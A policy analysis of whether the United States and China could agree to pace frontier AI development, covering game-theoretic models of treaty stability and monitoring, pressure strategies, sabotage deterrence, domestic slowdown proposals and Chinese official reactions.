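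Better inspections would not answer their argument that China would gain from a mutual slowdown, because that argument does not depend on verification. But the alternative they prefer has a time limit. They cite estimates that the Western advantage in the necessary equipment and skills will halve in five to ten years, and expect the longer period only if governments enforce their controls well. As China makes more of its own chips, export controls will affect less of its computing, and the United States will need access to Chinese factories and data centres to know how much computing China has.

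## Whether an agreed balance in AI would be stable

An agreed balance in AI would last only while neither country expected to do better by breaking it. That expectation would depend heavily on how fast their relative strength could change after the agreement.

### When a declining side would rather act now

James Fearon's *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995) expresses the commitment problem as a formula. Two states divide a benefit worth 1 each year. If they fight, the winner keeps all of it from then on. The rising state has a chance p₁ of winning this year and a higher chance p₂ from next year on. A benefit that comes a year later is worth δ times as much, and a war costs the declining state c.

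If the declining state fights now, it can expect

(1 − p₁) / (1 − δ) − c

If it waits, the rising state can try to buy peace by giving up the whole prize this year. It cannot credibly offer more, because nobody can hold it to a promise once it is stronger. From next year it will give the declining state only what that state could expect from fighting. Waiting is therefore worth at most

1 + δ × [(1 − p₂) / (1 − δ) − c]

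The declining state prefers to fight now if the first amount is larger, which simplifies to

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Suppose the discount factor δ is 0.9, the cost of fighting c is 1, and the rising state's chance of winning will jump from 40 to 70 percent. Fighting now is worth 5 to the declining state and waiting is worth at most 2.8, so it fights. If the chance will rise only to 45 percent, waiting is worth up to 5.05 and peace is possible. The rising state could go from 40 to 70 percent in six yearly steps of five points without giving its rival a reason to fight. Robert Powell generalised this result in 2006, showing that bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more in a single step than the two sides would save by not fighting.

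An agreement can therefore keep the peace without making the two sides equal, if it turns one large jump into several small steps.

A declining state has less reason to start a war if the war would be very destructive. If c were above 5 in the first example, the state would wait even if it expected to get nothing from next year on. For a nuclear war, c would be far higher than that. The United States and China are therefore more likely to consider less destructive ways of acting early, such as sabotage or a blockade.

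### If AI speeds up AI research

Power could shift in one large step if AI systems took over the work of improving AI. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this with an index of capability. At 0, AI can do the work of machine-learning engineers, and at 1 it surpasses human scientists in every field. Going from 0 to 1 at full speed takes 18 months, a figure from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The first half takes about 15 months and the second about three.

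On that path, a country that stayed six months behind the leader would trail by 0.10 on the index at month 6 and by 0.71 at month 18, a capability gap about seven times as large.

Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, doubt that AI will improve itself this explosively. Technologies usually bring diminishing returns, and they expect shortages of hardware and electricity to slow the leader. They also point out that a follower's progress would accelerate once its own systems reached the same stage. That would limit how long the leader stayed far ahead, but in Gan's scenario the leader would still have several months to use its advantage. A government that considers such a lead merely possible has some reason to act early.

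### Why a pause might have a time limit

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks how long the two countries could keep up a mutual pause. Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project, would have them reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and resume in 2040.

In Gan's main example, the follower starts six months behind the leader. At first, 81 percent of its progress comes from learning from the leader and the rest from its own research. The follower has less to learn as it gets closer, so it would need 12 months, rather than six, to catch a leader that had stopped.

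Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, doubling their computing power every six months, so a secret project that starts later can move faster. The follower would need 12 months to catch up if it broke the agreement at the start, 8.6 months if it did so after a year, and 5.7 months after two years. Gan contrasts this with Powell's shifts in power, because the ability to break out grows while the visible gap between the two countries' models stays the same.

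The countries then play a game with these payoffs:

| What happens | Payoff to a country |
|---|---|
| It secretly advances and the rival does not respond | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 0.6 |

If inspectors catch a secret project in time, the other country restarts its own programme and both race, so cheating is worth 1.0 instead of 3.2. A 32 percent chance of timely detection is enough to reduce the expected value of cheating to 2.5, the same as pausing.

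As the time to respond shrinks, monitoring must intensify to maintain that 32 percent chance. With w months available, it must produce an average of 0.383/w findings a month while a secret project is running. Each country gains 1.5 from cooperating rather than racing but, in the example, loses 27 for each unit of monitoring, so it will accept monitoring that produces at most 1.5/27, or 0.056, findings a month. The required rate reaches this limit when w falls to 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to that level at month 18.9, after which the burden of monitoring outweighs the benefit of the agreement.

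Gan finds two ways to extend the agreement. One is for both countries to also commit to equal safety research and let inspectors check it. This makes cooperation safer and so more valuable, the countries can tolerate a response time of 5.4 months, and the agreement lasts until month 25.5. The other is to halve the cost of monitoring, which extends the agreement to month 31.8. The game stops applying at that point, though cooperation hasn't failed, because the planned pause lasts 36 months and a cheater could no longer overtake the leader before the scheduled restart.

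### How much the dates depend on the inputs

| Change to Gan's main example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Leader would get 60% of the control at stake in a race, not 50% | 2.9 |
| Follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |
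| Full-speed development takes 36 months, not 18 | 19.1 |

Gan says no evidence shows how much countries value survival and control, so the exact dates mean little. The shrinking response time is a more reliable result, because it follows from the growth of computing power during a pause. In this model, a treaty that also froze the number of chips would keep the response time from shrinking, but it would leave both countries less able to expand ordinary uses of AI.

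The model also assumes that a country loses its strategic position as soon as its rival passes the paused frontier. In Gan's simulation, a leader that ignored the cheating and waited the full 36 months would still reach the top of the index first, at month 39.6. A breakout therefore matters only if the follower can exploit a temporary lead. The model leaves out the military secrets that inspections might reveal, which Coe and Vaynman consider a main reason arms control is rare.

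Gan's results complicate the case for parity. A follower that matched the leader's computing power but was still six months behind would need only 4.4 months to catch up, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Parity made the Cold War treaties acceptable to both sides, but in this model it leaves less time to respond to cheating.

### Widening the lead before negotiating

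In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire believes that China will accept serious limits only once it has concluded that it cannot catch up, so he recommends "maximum pressure" before any bargain. The United States would stop China from buying, renting or smuggling American chips, and from using American technology to make its own. He thinks this could extend the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24. He expects that China would then welcome even modest limits on American AI, and would comply with the agreement because superior American systems could detect cheating.

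The 2024 Geneva talks support his view of China's current priorities. By his account, the United States sent technical experts, while China sent diplomats who complained about export controls. He thinks the two alternatives to pressure are to let China catch up and hope it behaves well, or to wait for a disaster to change its mind.

Gan's model supports part of this. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity would add 1.3 months to its catch-up time, and halving the rate at which it learns from the leader would add 2.9 months. But a wider lead might increase the share of control the leader could expect to win in a race. The follower would then gain less from cooperating, and cooperation could end much sooner. Better security at American laboratories would slow China's catch-up, but it would not by itself make the agreement attractive to China.

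The more serious risk comes while the lead is widening. McGuire expects fear of falling behind to bring China to negotiate, but by Fearon's formula the same fear is a reason to act before the lead grows. McGuire also says little about why the United States would limit itself once it was far ahead. The naval conference of 1921 is a precedent, because the Americans offered to scrap unfinished ships even though they could best afford a race. But Congress did not want to pay for those ships, whereas AI companies are spending mostly private money.

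### Equal access, or a threat to hold China back

Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib start from the opposite assumption, that China will never agree to remain second. Their first proposal, in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025), was to merge leading American and Chinese companies into one laboratory with the best researchers and equipment in the world. The laboratory would train one base model and adapt it separately for each country. The two governments would also split the computing power used to run AI roughly equally.

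Goldstein and Salib argue that disarmament is a poor template for AI. A country that builds fewer missiles saves money, but one that gives up advanced AI loses medical and economic benefits. Software is also unusually easy to share, since a country can give a rival a copy of a model and keep the original. If both countries had the same model and similar numbers of chips, neither could dominate.

A joint laboratory would still need inspections, because either government could take the shared model and improve it in secret. An equal division of computing power would also greatly reduce the American share. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates the American advantage in AI computing at nine to one. If the computing power used to run models is now split in the same ratio, the American share would fall from 90 percent to 50 percent.

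By October 2026, Goldstein and Salib were proposing a harder bargain in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026). They write that the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling" to bring China into a mutual agreement on pacing, meaning deliberately slowing frontier AI development without stopping it. Like McGuire, they would use pressure, but they would offer to drop it in exchange for an arrangement that doesn't keep China permanently in second place. McGuire wants China to first give up hope of leading.

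The 1986 Semiconductor Agreement is somewhat encouraging because the United States eased its pressure on Japan as Japan complied on prices. But such a threat works only if the target believes that complying will end the pressure. The United States has changed its chip rules so many times since 2022 that China would have reason to doubt a promise to relax them.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a way to prevent dominance without a treaty in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They expect that if one country tried to dominate through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with spies and cyberattacks and, if necessary, by attacking data centres. The threat of sabotage would therefore lead each country to hold back. They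 call this "mutual assured AI malfunction" and compare it to nuclear deterrence.

Deterrence through the threat of sabotage doesn't require trust, and it suits large data centres, which are hard to hide and easy to damage. It also gives a weaker country some protection, because destroying a project is easier than matching it.

A country can usually recognise a nuclear attack, but it may not recognise a rival's bid for dominance in AI. A government that sees a huge data centre cannot easily tell whether it is running a customer service product or training a system that could disable the government's defences. Waiting may leave the government too late to respond, while attacking may start a war over nothing. An opinion article, *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty*, calls the result "a profoundly uneasy balance" that could escalate. Goldstein and Salib also note that experts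 disagree sharply about whether a country could disable its rival's AI without starting a full-scale war.

Easy sabotage discourages the leader from trying to break away, but in Fearon's calculation it also lowers c, the cost of acting early, for a country that fears decline. Deterrence would be safer if the two countries had agreed on which projects were forbidden and could inspect them, but those arrangements would already amount to most of a treaty.

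### Détente while China is behind

The historian Niall Ferguson wants the United States and China to negotiate now. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026) compares the present with 1945–49, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. His main example is Mythos, a model from Anthropic that found serious flaws in widely used software, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic expected others to match Mythos within six to 18 months. Ferguson argues that, until then, China had reason to fear a cyberattack it could not answer.

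He thinks China might respond by moving against Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips. Without invading, it could claim the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and dare the United States to resist. As the declining side, China would be acting early, but in a way that harmed it less than a war would.

The Soviet Union would not limit its arsenal until it had caught up, but Ferguson argues that China should want limits now "precisely because it is behind" and therefore vulnerable. He also thinks the United States has good reasons to settle because it has used up many of its missiles in the war with Iran and spends more on interest than on defence. He wants the two countries to stop models as capable as Mythos from spreading, much as the nuclear powers tried to stop the spread of the bomb.

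The nuclear analogy also weakens Ferguson's argument. In 1946, when the American nuclear monopoly made the Soviet Union most vulnerable, the Soviets rejected the Baruch Plan for international control and went on to build their own bomb. Ferguson's direct evidence about Chinese thinking is an article in which Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, calls for research into the risks of new technologies and "special protection of national strategic assets". The article shows concern, but Chen proposes protection rather than negotiation. McGuire looks at the same gap and concludes that China is not yet worried enough to bargain.

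### A race without a finish line

Arbel and Tokson reject the premise that one country can win the military AI race. Unlike the race to the Moon, it has no endpoint that a country could reach first. A country could make its lead permanent only by conquering its rival, destroying its rival's ability to do AI research, or threatening its rival into submission. They argue that politicians who promise victory should say whether they mean one of these.

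They also think that leaders help their followers. In September 2024 the American company OpenAI released o1, its first model to work through problems at length before answering. OpenAI kept most of its methods secret, but competitors could see that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Anthropic has reported that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. The companies could use these exchanges to train their own models.

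A country has less reason to fight to prevent a rival's dominance if that dominance would be brief. But Arbel and Tokson do not conclude that the competition is safe. If each country treats the other's investment as a threat, both may rush and neglect safety. A government that believes its rival is close to a superweapon might also attack first, even if it is wrong.

A short lead could still be enough for dominance if its holder used it quickly, for instance to break into a rival's military networks. Arbel and Tokson reply that even very advanced AI might not neutralise China's nuclear weapons, many of which are not connected to computer networks. A cyberattack could therefore do great damage without giving the attacker lasting control, which makes dominance less likely but might not reassure the country attacked.

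### Slowing down at home first

Some Americans want to slow their own companies without waiting for China. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, opposes a general pause but called in September 2026 for AI companies to slow their progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block dangerous training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

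*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a more measurable rule. Companies would report how they use their computing power, and an independent auditor would check the reports. The companies would then have to move computing power from making models more capable to other uses, such as serving customers and safety research. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an explosion in AI capability by about a year. They think this delay is too short to prevent disaster, and would use it to arrange something more durable.

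Slowing AI development in the United States could slow China as well. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) points out that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy and fewer advances to steal. Parrack adds that the United States could accept a slowdown because its advantage in computing power matters more than a few months' lead in research. As AI improves, a country with more chips can run more AI researchers and workers.

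In Gan's model, the effect of a pacing rule depends heavily on its details. If both countries race at full speed, the probability of catastrophe is 80 percent. A rule that makes the leader's researchers use an older model, which resembles Amodei's waiting period, raises it to 87 percent if the follower keeps racing, because the delay comes late in development, when AI is most dangerous, and lets the follower catch up. Limiting capability research to 5 percent of computing power throughout development, with 25 percent going to safety, lowers the probability to 41 percent. These figures rest on a very pessimistic scenario and on the assumption that all danger ends when the first country finishes, but the comparison is still a reason to spread a slowdown over the whole of development.

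### How Chinese officials and writers see pacing

Chinese officials have treated the calls for a slowdown with suspicion. On 14 September 2026 Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, called the American debate "fear-mongering" that would hamper "sound global AI governance", according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026).

In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, published by the state-run Global Times, Qi (2026) reports that Chinese experts see no real difference between Americans who want to slow AI down and those who refuse. In their view, both groups want to contain China and preserve American "technological hegemony", and Amodei's letter was meant to protect the American lead. They warn that zero-sum thinking could split the world's AI supply chain, and call for open and inclusive governance.

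The suspicion has some basis. Ferguson notes that in May 2026 Anthropic urged American policymakers "to lock in a 12-24 month lead". Parrack's reassurance to Americans would also sound very different in Beijing. If both countries slow down and the United States keeps nine times as much computing power, China could reasonably think the arrangement would keep it in second place permanently.

According to McGuire, leading Chinese military thinkers describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and believe Soviet concessions contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) recounts that when an American in Beijing praised nuclear cooperation, the reply was "That did not end well for the Soviet Union". Arms control is a weak explanation for the Soviet collapse, since economic trouble was already pushing Gorbachev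 towards concessions. But an American negotiator who cites the Cold War treaties as a model may remind Chinese officials of the Soviet Union's defeat.

### Does a lead last?

The evidence on how long a lead lasts differs by the kind of lead. Ideas spread quickly; for example, DeepSeek took four months to respond to o1. Arbel and Tokson accept that leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-printing machines have lasted for decades, because these depend on factories, capital and practical skills that are hard to copy. The Soviet Union had the same difficulty copying chips and disks.

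AI combines both kinds, since models have spread quickly while the equipment for making the best chips has not. McGuire estimated that China would produce only 2 percent as much AI computing power as American companies in 2026, but Parrack's nine-to-one ratio implies that China has about 11 percent as much in total. The first figure covers one year's production and the second covers existing resources, but the difference suggests that China depends heavily on foreign chips. If so, stricter controls could widen the American lead for some years.

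So far, a large lead in chips has not produced an equally large lead in models. The chip lead would matter more if AI did most of the research, since chips would then take the place of researchers. A useful test is whether the gap between the two countries' best models grows as American companies automate more of their research. If the gap stays near seven months, Arbel and Tokson's view becomes more convincing.

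### Does pressure bring the follower to the table or harden it?

Pressure has worked best when the target depended on the country applying it and the demand was limited, as when the United States pressed Japan over chip prices in 1986. Pressure did not keep Japan in the naval treaties in 1934. Gorbachev accepted unequal missile cuts under American pressure, but he also faced an economic crisis.

China's recent behaviour fits the hardening view better. It answered tariffs with restrictions on rare earths and kept its own companies from getting American chips they wanted. Its retaliation led to a truce in 2025, so pressure can produce a deal when both sides can apply it. But the truce only postponed some restrictions and did not make China accept a lower rank.

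McGuire could fairly reply that nobody has tried his policy. American controls have had gaps from the start, and in 2026 Washington was approving chip sales while restricting rentals. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, describes a US choice between dealmaking with China and strict enforcement, and predicts something in between. Such a mixture would test neither approach properly. It could put enough pressure on China to justify self-sufficiency while leaving it enough access to keep competing.

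### Does shared danger outweigh rank?

Fear has produced agreements before. McGuire notes that the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline and banned most nuclear tests within nine months of the Cuban missile crisis. He thinks China's leaders are less willing to compromise because they have never been through a similar crisis.

Shared danger has so far been enough to get the United States and China to talk about AI, but not to agree on limits. On the day Guo dismissed the American debate, Trump wrote that the only guardrail the United States needed was a strong and smart president. Ten days later Trump met Xi in Washington, and they agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel. This roughly matched Campbell's (2026) expectation in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* that a broad slowdown was unlikely but narrower cooperation was possible.

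The danger from terrorists and criminals is the easiest one for the United States and China to discuss, because neither country loses rank by keeping dangerous models away from them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in an interview during the May summit that the countries would develop "best practices" for this purpose, as quoted in ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* finds that experts in both countries already broadly agree on which uses of AI are harmful and which countermeasures are reasonable. The Center for American Progress argues that talks about the pace of AI development likewise require shared self-interest rather than trust.

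Greater danger would not necessarily make a pause easier to enforce. Gan's main example uses milder risks than the AI Futures Project's scenario, in which a race has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. At that level of risk, a country that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race. Its threat to race would not be believable, so no amount of monitoring would deter cheating. The threat becomes believable after about six months of safety research, and cooperation can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If the chance of catastrophe is 28 percent, the threat is believable from the start, but the countries gain so little from cooperating that the agreement fails almost immediately unless monitoring becomes cheaper.
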